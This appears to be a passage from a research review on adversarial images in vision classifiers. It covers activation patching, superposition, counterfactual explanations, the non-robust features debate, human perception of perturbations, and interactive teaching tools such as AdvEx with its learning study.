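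Another explanation is that the two counts come from different images. Each attacked set contains only the images on which the attack succeeded, and at 0.1 those are presumably the ones on which the classifier was easiest to fool. Running both attacks on a fixed set of images would distinguish between the two explanations.

AEVis's curves and activation maps describe individual images, while the neurons and connections in Bluff's graph describe medians over a set of images. That set can hold more than 900 attacked images for a single class, and a median can hide what happened in any one of them. Suppose a neuron's activations for three clean images are 1, 5 and 9, and the attack changes them to 9, 5 and 1. The median is 5 both times, so Bluff would show no excitation, although the activation changed by 8 in two of the three images.

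### Swapping activations between the two runs

A feature can change a lot without affecting the answer. Suppose we rebuild the ten-number classifier with three hidden units. Unit A adds up the first five products, unit B adds up the last five, and the score is A + B. Unit C computes ten times the sum of all ten products, but it has no effect on the score.

| | Clean | Adversarial (ε = 0.5) | Change |
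|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Unit B | −9 | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| Unit C | −30 | 20 | 50 |
| Score (A + B) | −3 | 2 | 5 |

Ranked by change, unit C comes first by a factor of 20, and it has no effect at all. To find out which units matter, one can copy activations from one run into the other, a test called activation patching:

1. Run the clean image and save its activations.
2. Run the adversarial image, but replace one unit or feature map with its clean value.
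3. Let the network compute the rest of the run from there.
4. Record the margin, and divide the amount regained by the amount that the attack took away.

Restoring unit A lowers the score from 2 to −0.5, which undoes half of the attack and brings back the correct label. Restoring unit B does the same, and restoring unit C has no effect. This test works like putting clean pixels back, but at a later layer. Restoring a whole layer would be pointless in a network where everything passes through that layer, because the later layers would compute the same values as they did for the clean image.

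The swap also works in the other direction, by putting an adversarial activation into the clean run. Giving only unit A its adversarial value raises the clean score from −3 to −0.5, which isn't enough to change the label, so at ε = 0.5 the wrong answer needs both changes. At ε = 1, the adversarial score is 7, and either change alone produces the wrong label. Restoring unit A's clean value leaves the score at 2, so someone who looked only at labels might conclude that unit A was irrelevant. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes the two directions as revealing different logical arrangements, "and" in one case and "or" in the other.

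*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also recommends measuring the result as a difference between logits. It warns that the test can fail if a clean activation doesn't fit the activations around it, if several circuits do the same job, or if the information is spread over a combination of units. It therefore advises adding controls, such as swapping activations that should have no effect. Clean and adversarial images suit the method because it works best when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

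Activations at one position in an image can also hold information about other parts of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects in unattacked images. One image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. Copying the middle-layer activations for object A from the first image to the second changed the count from 1 to 2, although object A was in both. By that depth, its activations held information about the rest of the scene. An activation that changes at the panda's ear may likewise reflect a change in pixels elsewhere.

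The cases from AEVis and Bluff don't include this test. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete neurons in a later version of Bluff, and the AEVis expert described some of his causal steps as speculation. Copying the clean values of the boundary-detecting map into the adversarial run would show whether the ear detector recovers and how much of the gap between "panda" and "guenon" returns. Doing the same with an unrelated map that changed by a similar amount would be the control.

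### Plotting the last layer

The list of activations just before the logits is often called the image's representation. In a ResNet-50 it has 2,048 numbers, which a plot has to reduce to two. Each image is then a point, and an attack is an arrow from the original image's point to the altered image's. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) describes AdvEx, a teaching tool that animates this movement.

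The step from the representation *h* to the logits is usually linear. Each class *c* has its own list of weights $w_c$, and its logit is the weighted sum $w_c \cdot h$, plus a constant. If the attack moves the representation by Δ*h*, the fox logit gains $(w_{\text{fox}} - w_{\text{cat}}) \cdot \Delta h$ on the cat logit. For example, if the representation is only two numbers, the cat logit and then the fox logit, the attack on the cat picture moves it from (5, 3) to (5.5, 9). This move has a length of about 6 and takes the fox logit from 2 below the cat logit to 3.5 above it, a gain of 5.5. A move of the same length that raised both logits equally would leave the label unchanged. The gain depends only on how far the representation moves along the direction $w_{\text{fox}} - w_{\text{cat}}$, so a plot with that direction as one of its axes shows the gain directly.

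Most plots use other axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions in which the plotted images vary most. Distances in a PCA plot are never longer than the actual distances, but they can be much shorter, because the plot leaves out movement in every other direction. This can matter for attacks. You et al. cite an earlier detection method based on the finding that adversarial images put abnormal weight on low-ranked components, which a plot of the top two would not show.

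t-SNE, another common method, doesn't try to preserve distances at all. It converts them into probabilities that two points are neighbours, using a narrower scale where points are crowded and a wider one where they are sparse. It then shifts the points around on the page until the neighbour probabilities there match as well as possible. Points that are close neighbours tend to stay together. The gaps between clusters and the sizes of clusters mean little, and both can change with the settings or the random starting layout.

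If a panda's point jumps into the gibbon cluster on a t-SNE plot, its representation has probably become more like those of gibbons. But the length of the jump isn't proportional to how far the representation moved or how wrong the model is. The clean and adversarial images need to go into the same t-SNE run, since positions in separate plots aren't comparable. Distances and nearest neighbours computed from all 2,048 numbers in the representation avoid these problems.

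### Interference between features

Superposition could explain why activating an unrelated feature, such as the blue birds in Bluff's example, helps change the prediction from one snake to another. Superposition is the overlap between features that arises when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions.

Suppose the two-number representation also has to represent a third class, bus. The cat direction is (1, 0), the fox direction is (0, 1), and the bus direction is (−0.71, 0.71). Evidence for a class moves the representation along that class's direction, and the class's logit measures how far the representation extends along it. An image with 0.5 units of evidence for cat, 0.45 for fox and none for bus has the representation (0.5, 0.45), so the model predicts "cat". If an attack adds 0.1 units of bus evidence and leaves the cat and fox evidence unchanged, the representation moves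 to (0.43, 0.52) and the model predicts "fox", even though there is still more evidence for cat than for fox.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a task like this one, where the correct class is by definition the one with the most evidence. They derived the most efficient perturbation for moving an input from one class to another. It changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how well that class's direction lines up with the difference between the directions of the two classes involved in the move. In the example above, the bus evidence would change most. If the bus direction were (0.71, 0.71), the bus evidence wouldn't change at all, even though the model would still fit three classes into two dimensions.

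Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, without using it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer. Attacks also transferred between models that arranged their features similarly. When the training data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% of attacks on one model fooled another, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied freely.

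The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension but was hesitant to say how much superposition matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 models that represented 100 features in 20 hidden units. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so how features are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

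Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on small photographs and forced the representation through a bottleneck of a chosen width just before the logits. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Part of the high correlation may come from the design, since a two-dimensional representation has few ways to get from "truck" to "car".

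In the same experiments, the class directions overlapped far less with ten dimensions, but the networks were about as easy to fool. At ε = 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take these similar figures as evidence that reduced capacity isn't the only cause of the vulnerability. But the figures don't fit easily with their view that overlap between class directions makes image classifiers vulnerable, because reducing the overlap hardly changed accuracy under attack. In these networks, the overlap may matter more for an attack's side effects than for whether the attack is possible. Interference in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, could still play a part. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They offer it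 as a complement to explanations based on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Sparse autoencoders on attacked images

No one knows in advance which features an ordinary network uses, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned patterns. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 and found that they rebuilt the activations more accurately when the network had stronger adversarial training. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but acknowledge that the measure is indirect.

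They also counted how many learned features were active, averaged over 100,000 images for each condition:

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Projected gradient descent nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method barely changed the number. However, an autoencoder may also use more features to describe activations unlike those in its training data, and the table has no column for random noise to compare against.

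Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary study of 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They used CLIP, a large vision transformer, with autoencoders that represent each layer's 768 activations as 49,152 features. They first checked that the autoencoders don't just filter out the attack. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations in layer 2, 5 or 8, the model still classified 99% of the clean images correctly and only 1% to 2% of the attacked ones. In layer 11, the figures were 86% and 11%, so the autoencoder there lost some of the ordinary information and some of the attack.

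The rest of the study compares how many features are active for clean, attacked and noisy images, and how much the sets of active features overlap. Neither team reset individual features to their clean values, so the extra active features could be causes of the wrong answer or side effects of it.

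## Does the perturbation itself explain the prediction?

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for the model's output to change. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a person whose online loan application is rejected. She learns that the bank's software would have approved it if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. An adversarial image similarly shows that the network would have classified a panda image as a gibbon if its pixels had differed by a certain amount. The perturbation might therefore serve as an explanation without any heat map or analysis of hidden units.

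### One search with two uses

Freiesleben credits Wachter and co-authors (2017) with bringing counterfactuals into machine learning. The first line below is the search for a counterfactual as he writes it, and the second is Carlini and Wagner's minimum-size attack with κ = 0:

$$\text{counterfactual:}\quad \min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y')$$

$$\text{attack:}\quad \min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\right)$$

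Both look for an altered input $x'$ that stays close to the original $x$. In the first line, *d* measures the distance between the two inputs, $d'$ measures how far the model's answer $f(x')$ is from the desired answer $y'$, and λ balances the two terms. The attack has the same structure, with *c* in place of λ.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, derived upper limits on the distance between their solutions, and checked those limits on several real datasets.

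The choice of distance measure can still change the answer completely. If distance is the largest change to any one number, the nearest class 1 input for the ten-number classifier changes all ten numbers by just over 0.3. If distance is how many numbers change, changing any one of them by just over 3 is enough. The second result can be stated in one sentence: if the ninth number had been just under 2 instead of 5, the model would have predicted class 1.

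### What separates an explanation from an attack

Freiesleben reports that Wachter and co-authors call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". But they say counterfactual explanations favour a few changes, while attacks favour invisible ones and often produce inputs that could not occur in reality.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020), by Browne and Swift, treats searching for a counterfactual explanation and searching for an adversarial example as formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, they argue that a badly chosen distance makes an explanation less relevant, but it is still an explanation, and that attacks also work in the physical world. They say the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. An applicant understands "salary", but nobody can make sense of a list of 150,528 pixel changes.

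Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. This classifier still has counterfactuals, because one can alter a handwritten 3 until it really is a 9, but it has no adversarial images, because it never misclassifies anything. He concludes that an adversarial image must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

His second, less important distinction is closeness. A counterfactual has to be the nearest input with another label, while an attack can succeed from further away. Without this requirement, an explanation may include changes that made no difference, such as a change of gender in a loan application when the software would have made the same decision anyway. When the attack changes every input of the ten-number classifier by 0.5, undoing any three of the ten changes still leaves the answer as class 1.

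People still see a panda in the perturbed panda image, so GoogLeNet's "gibbon" label is a misclassification and the image is adversarial. It probably isn't a counterfactual in Freiesleben's strict sense, because the attack used a fixed perturbation size of .007 and a smaller change may have been enough to change the label. An attack that found the nearest image with another label would produce an image that meets both definitions, provided that people still saw a panda. Its perturbation would be just as hard to put into words.

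It is harder to decide whether the altered panda is a "possible" image. Freiesleben thinks that adversarial images close to the original are often realistic pictures of a kind the model has never seen, and that meaningless inputs lie further away.

The thought experiment shows that the two concepts differ, but real image classifiers are far from perfect. Freiesleben explains that their nearest counterfactuals are usually adversarial because training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike the training images, and the model is unreliable on such inputs.

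To make image counterfactuals readable, researchers add constraints that keep them close to real pictures. In one of Freiesleben's examples, the resulting counterfactual shows that a digit classifier relies on the line at the lower left to tell a 6 from a 5. Such constraints can also hide what the model responds to. In the version of the ten-number classifier with an eleventh input, that input has a weight of 40 and is 0 in every clean example. Changing it alone by just over 0.075 changes the label. A search restricted to realistic inputs would never find this change, even though the eleventh input is the model's greatest weakness.

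### Training on the wrong labels

A person may see only noise in a perturbation that contains patterns the model learned from its training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is often the case. They call such patterns non-robust features. With two classes, written as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a useful but non-robust feature *f* satisfies

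$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] < 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and δ is any allowed perturbation.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. In class +1 they average 1 and 0.2, and in class −1 they average −1 and −0.2. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. The second number predicts the class better, because its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for the first. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can lower the second number's average in class +1 from 0.2 to −0.3, which indicates the wrong class, while the first number's average falls only from 1 to 0.5 and still indicates the right one.

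To find out whether real perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into another.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
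5. Train a new classifier on these relabelled images alone.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, a training image might show a dog with the label "cat". The new classifier never saw an unaltered image during training, yet it did far better on ordinary test images than the 10% that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
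|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-rule target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test harder. If every dog picture is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will label ordinary dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing. To recognise dogs correctly, it has to learn from the perturbations that made the first classifier label other animals "dog".

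Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on both clean and attacked images. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new classifier did well on clean images but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore affect how vulnerable a classifier is, even when the training method stays the same.

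### The objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features, which he had shown to be robust. With the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the success in that version could come from robust features. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With the images relabelled by a fixed rule, his classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. He concluded that this version of the experiment gave stronger evidence.

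Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't rely on shared features. He altered CIFAR-10 images so that one network would misclassify them but ten separately trained networks would still label them correctly. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, this attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the altered images the target label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

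He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting every label by one class. A classifier trained on images with his special perturbations gave ordinary test images the shifted label 75.9% of the time and the correct label 2.5% of the time. It had learned from the visible objects and had learned nothing useful about the classes from the perturbations.

When Nakkiran trained a classifier on images with ordinary perturbations, it gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so it learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations. When he limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations instead, the classifier learned more from the perturbations, giving the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. How much a new classifier learns from the perturbations evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

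He also built a dataset with no non-robust features, in which every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white. One in ten images had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9 on this dataset. But after a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted even the mislabelled images, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image.

The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accepted most of this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial images come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs won't remove them all. They see Nakkiran's attack as further support, because a new classifier learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer to other networks.

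Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was only copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying could not produce good accuracy on ordinary images unless the copied features were useful there. They add that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment and keeps both categories. It uses "adversarial bugs" to mean attacks that exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights.

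One simple check on a single adversarial image is to run it through several networks trained separately on the same data. If they make the same mistake, the perturbation probably contains a pattern that they all learned. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, since even ordinary perturbations fooled Nakkiran's newly trained network only about half the time.

In both cases, the perturbation faithfully shows a change that alters this model's prediction. If it contains a useful non-robust feature, it also shows something the model uses to recognise ordinary images of the target class. It may still reveal little about why the clean image got its original label. In the ten-number classifier, the same ten signs push every class 0 input towards class 1, so the perturbation doesn't show that the ninth number contributed −5 to the clean score, more than any other number.

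### When a perturbation looks like something

The two-number example also suggests why adversarial training could make perturbations easier to read. The best ordinary classifier for that data weights each number by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, the strongest attack moves the second number 20 times as far as the first. But the classes differ five times as much in the first number as in the second, so the perturbation doesn't resemble a step from one class to the other.

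Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of this kind and find that training against attacks works much like adding variance in every direction. If we add 1 to both variances, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.2, so the attack now moves the first number about 2.5 times as far as the second. This is much closer to the real difference.

Ilyas and colleagues cite Tsipras and co-authors' observation that, in real networks, the gradients of adversarially trained models look more meaningful to people. Since attacks follow these gradients, perturbations against such models should also look more like the target class. But such a perturbation explains the adversarially trained model, not an ordinary model for the same task, which may rely on quite different patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model uses non-robust features, its explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful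 to people. Getting explanations that are both would require training the model differently.

### Can people guess the machine's label?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, participants saw images that had caused a machine to give "surprising answers" and guessed those answers. Many of the images were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network had confidently labelled as objects. The others were altered digits, photographs with a small disturbance in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

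Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often participants agreed on average:

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
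| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs altered in a corner: 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures: 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

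The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would also count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half the images or more.

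The wrong answers on offer also affected how often people agreed with the network. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed participants ten images, including a glowing orange curve that a network labelled "volcano". For that image, the options were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar shape. Across the ten images, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the other three labels were random, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out poor answers, without recognising the particular object the network had named.

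Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18. Participants had to pick which of three images matched a label, and they did no better than chance.

The photographs altered in a corner are the best evidence that people can sometimes read a perturbation, but these changes were visible, and the researchers who designed the attack had noticed that they sometimes resembled tiny pictures of the target class. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda image, even when forced to choose. They suggest that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight, so it doesn't prove that people and networks recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because some attacks fool networks with obvious changes of colour or pose.

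Subtle perturbations can still affect people, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Elsayed and colleagues had earlier found a small effect with images flashed for about 70 milliseconds, though they had adapted their attack to human vision. But a perturbation that nudges someone's choice between "cat" and "dog" doesn't necessarily show that person what the network responded to.

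### Turning an attack into a heat map

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, use an attack to explain the prediction for a clean image. Their method, Feature Activation Map Explanation, shows where pixels would have to change to weaken the model's prediction:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute value, so that influential pixels change the most.
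3. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the logit, and repeat this process 500 times.
4. Take the size of each pixel's total change, ignoring whether it became lighter or darker.
5. Convert the result to grey, blur it, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

FAME avoids the even speckle of a fast gradient sign perturbation because it keeps the relative sizes of the derivatives. Each step changes the most influential value by 1/255, so after 500 steps the total change may be large enough to see.

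Zhang and Günther tested FAME on 5,000 ImageNet images and five networks, comparing it with Grad-CAM and three of its variants. At a middle threshold, FAME's maps overlapped the marked location of the object by 29%, compared with 23% for Grad-CAM and 33% for the best variant, FullGradCAM. Removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked most important harmed the model's predictions more than using any other method's ranking, scoring 0.43 against 0.27 for the next best. When they removed half the pixels, FullGradCAM did slightly better, scoring 2.29 to FAME's 2.17.

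They also used the method to test Grad-CAM's assumption that each cell of its small grid depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. In their examples from deep networks, cells often depended on pixels far outside that area, so Grad-CAM may highlight the wrong place.

Zhang and Günther used a method called FAME to find the pixels that led a face recognition network to rate two photographs of the same person as similar. FAME often scored better than other methods, but sometimes by less than a percentage point. In a test on people wearing sunglasses, they restored pixels in order of importance and averaged the recognition accuracy over the steps. With their largest network, FAME scored 92.1 and the next-best method 91.2. They describe FAME as relatively slow and have not yet tested it on vision transformers.

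FAME measures how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the prediction. In the ten-number classifier, FAME would give all ten inputs the same importance, even though the ninth contributes far more to the clean score than the tenth. FAME also blurs the perturbation and discards its sign, which removes its fine pattern. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, that pattern holds much of the information the model uses, so a FAME map can show where the model is sensitive but not what it detects there.

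## How do interactive tools show an attack, and what do learners gain?

Several teams have built web pages where a learner can run an attack and watch the classifier's output change as the attack gets stronger, which a printed perturbation can't show. In *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, Norton and Qi (2017) describe what they believed was the first of these pages.

The user picks a handwritten digit from MNIST, chooses an attack and sets its strength with a slider. The page shows the clean digit above a bar chart of the probabilities that a convolutional network gives the ten classes. After a click, the adversarial digit appears beside the clean one with its own bar chart. The attacks include the fast gradient sign method and a targeted attack that repeatedly changes the two most influential pixels until the network predicts the chosen class or too many pixels have changed.

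Showing all ten probabilities before and after the attack is a clear improvement on the famous panda figure, which gives only the top label and its confidence. But the learner has to compare the two digits to find the changed pixels.

Norton and Qi tested speed, which matters when a user is waiting for the next picture. Drawing the images in the user's browser instead of on the server cut the average response time from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds. They also made a faster version of the two-pixel attack. When allowed to change up to a fifth of the pixels, it fooled the network on 86.7% of the test digits, the same share as the original, and took 0.48 seconds per image instead of 0.81. None of these figures measures whether users understood attacks better afterwards.

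You and colleagues object that changes to black-and-white digits are easy to see, so a learner who has only seen such attacks might conclude that adversarial images are easy to spot. They also point out that placing two images side by side helps little when the images look identical. Their worry about overconfidence is plausible, but they didn't test it. Researchers could do so by asking people who have used the tool to sort a mix of clean and attacked photographs.

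### Using AdvEx

Yuzhe You and colleagues built AdvEx for people who know some machine learning but nothing about attacks. They first interviewed three learners and three teachers. One teacher said that people can see the differences between two images but still not know why the model misclassifies one of them.

AdvEx opens on a scatterplot in which each circle is an image from CIFAR-10. The left half of each circle is coloured by the image's true class and the right half by the current prediction. The user clicks a circle to choose an image, sets the perturbation size with a slider and presses a button to start the attack. The circles then move and change colour, and a pair of bars shows how far the model's accuracy on the whole dataset has fallen. AdvEx also shows a second model alongside the first, under the same kind of attack.

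For the fast gradient sign method, the slider has four positions: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Another teacher hoped learners would use it to find the threshold at which an image becomes misclassified, but if the threshold were 0.015, they could tell only that the label changes somewhere between 0.01 and 0.02. Whoever sets up AdvEx can choose other sizes, so finer steps would be easy to add.

A panel for the chosen image shows the clean image, the noise and the adversarial image, along with the true label and the current prediction. In a repeating animation, the clean image and the noise slide together and fade into the adversarial image. The user can enlarge the images and compare them side by side. The panel shows very well what an attack is made of, but users can't tell from the noise image which changes mattered, because the fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the same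 amount.

A bar chart next to these images has a pair of bars for each class, showing the confidence before and after the attack. Pointing at a pair gives the exact difference. One expert noticed that the chart can show how ZOO, the black-box attack in AdvEx, pushes an image only just past the decision boundary. A learner who had seen only the fast gradient sign method might otherwise assume that fooled models are always very confident.

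The bars can also mislead because they show probabilities, not logits. A class's bar can drop even when its logit rises, as with the cat picture. A second chart showing the logits would make this clear.

The panel also doesn't label what the model predicted before the attack. If the true label is "dog" and the current prediction is "cat", the attack may have caused the error, or the model may have been wrong all along. In *FGSM Explainer*, Guo, Tse and colleagues describe an earlier tool with the same five panels and give an accuracy of 94.0% for VGG-16, one of the networks in AdvEx. At that rate, about 6 images in 100 would be misclassified before any attack. An expert who tried AdvEx asked for the original and current predictions to appear together. A careful user can work out the original prediction by finding the tallest "before" bar, but a beginner may not think to do so.

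Finally, the user can play the attack step by step. Short explanations and animations show how the image goes into the model and how the attack uses the result to compute the noise and add it to the image. Each step appears only after the previous one finishes, and the user can replace the default picture with the one they chose. One participant still wanted more detail about the gradients.

The animation explains how the attacker found the perturbation, but not why it works when random noise of the same size usually fails. You et al. suggest extending AdvEx to ordinary noise and blurring, mainly to teach the effects of poor image quality. A button that applied random noise of the same size as the perturbation would also let learners compare the two.

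AdvEx uses colour to distinguish classes, so it can handle at most 12 at a time. ImageNet, the dataset used in the panda-to-"gibbon" example, has 1,000 classes, so a teacher would have to select a few of them to load.

### Newer tools

*AdvAttackVis* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2024) draws each attacked image as a line across four vertical scales: the confidence before the attack, the label before, the label after and the confidence after. In one example, the classifier labels a handwritten 6 as "6" with 100% confidence before the attack and as "9" with 61% confidence after it. This display gives the information that the expert missed in AdvEx.

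Showing confidence is also useful when an attack fails, because a report of only success or failure would hide any drop in confidence. Ding and colleagues attacked 2,075 digits that their network had classified correctly, and 99.6% of the attacks succeeded. The seven digits that kept their labels all started at 100% confidence, and none ended above 73%.

AdvAttackVis is less suited to exploring the size of a perturbation. Its attack uses a second network, a generator, which learns to produce perturbations for any digit. The limit on their size is one of the generator's training settings, so a learner has to retrain the generator to try another limit.

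The tool also shows heat maps of the clean and adversarial digits side by side. In the maps for a handwritten 0, Ding and colleagues see the network's attention shift to the upper left, which they say caused the wrong label. The maps can't establish that, because the second one explains the wrong class and not "0". The ten successful attacks they examined this way were also unusual, because they chose cases with low confidence in the wrong label, although most had high confidence. This case study, which they carried out themselves, is their evidence that the system is usable and effective.

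*Panda or Gibbon?* (You and Zhao, 2024) turns AdvEx's approach into a guided introduction that compares an ordinary ResNet-34 with an adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial attack app! Want to confuse a neural network?*, a developer presents a page where users draw an apple or a pear, add attack noise and watch each layer respond. The developer also challenges users to draw a picture that resists the attack, which requires more thought than watching an attack succeed.

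*VisMoDAl* (2025) is for analysts of image-captioning models and deals with corrupted images instead of attacks. It shows the original and corrupted images together and compares the things mentioned in each caption with the correct ones, so an analyst can see whether an error was there before the corruption.

In the classroom game from *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025), pupils aged 10 to 15 change their own appearance or surroundings, rather than adding invisible noise, until an image classifier makes a confident mistake. They can see and name everything they changed, which isn't possible with a fast gradient sign perturbation. But the game can't show them how small a successful change can be.

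### What the AdvEx study found

AdvEx has the most direct evidence about learning. You et al. recruited 12 people aged 21 to 31 at a university, who all had some experience with machine learning but almost no experience with attacks. Each took a quiz with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches. They then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the fast gradient sign method. The final quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones on the taught material.

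The main analysis leaves out the two people who got fewer than half of the basic questions right on the first quiz. The other ten used AdvEx for an average of about 16 minutes.

| Group and questions | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten participants, taught material | 50% | 93.33% | 0.00011 |
| Ten participants, basic questions | 85% | 82.5% | 0.34 |
| All twelve, taught material | 51.67% | 90% | 0.00011 |
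| All twelve, basic questions | 75% | 77.08% | 0.59 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests, which compare each person's two scores and estimate how often chance alone would produce an average difference at least this large. For the taught material, that is about once in 9,000 times. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 58 percentage points for the average gain. Including the two excluded people hardly changes the result.

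The participants almost certainly knew more after the session than before it. You et al. conclude that AdvEx is highly effective, but that is harder to establish because the study had no comparison group. Nobody knows how much the same people would have learned from 16 minutes with a good web page. The participants also expected a second quiz, and the three best performers on the two quizzes would receive an extra $10.

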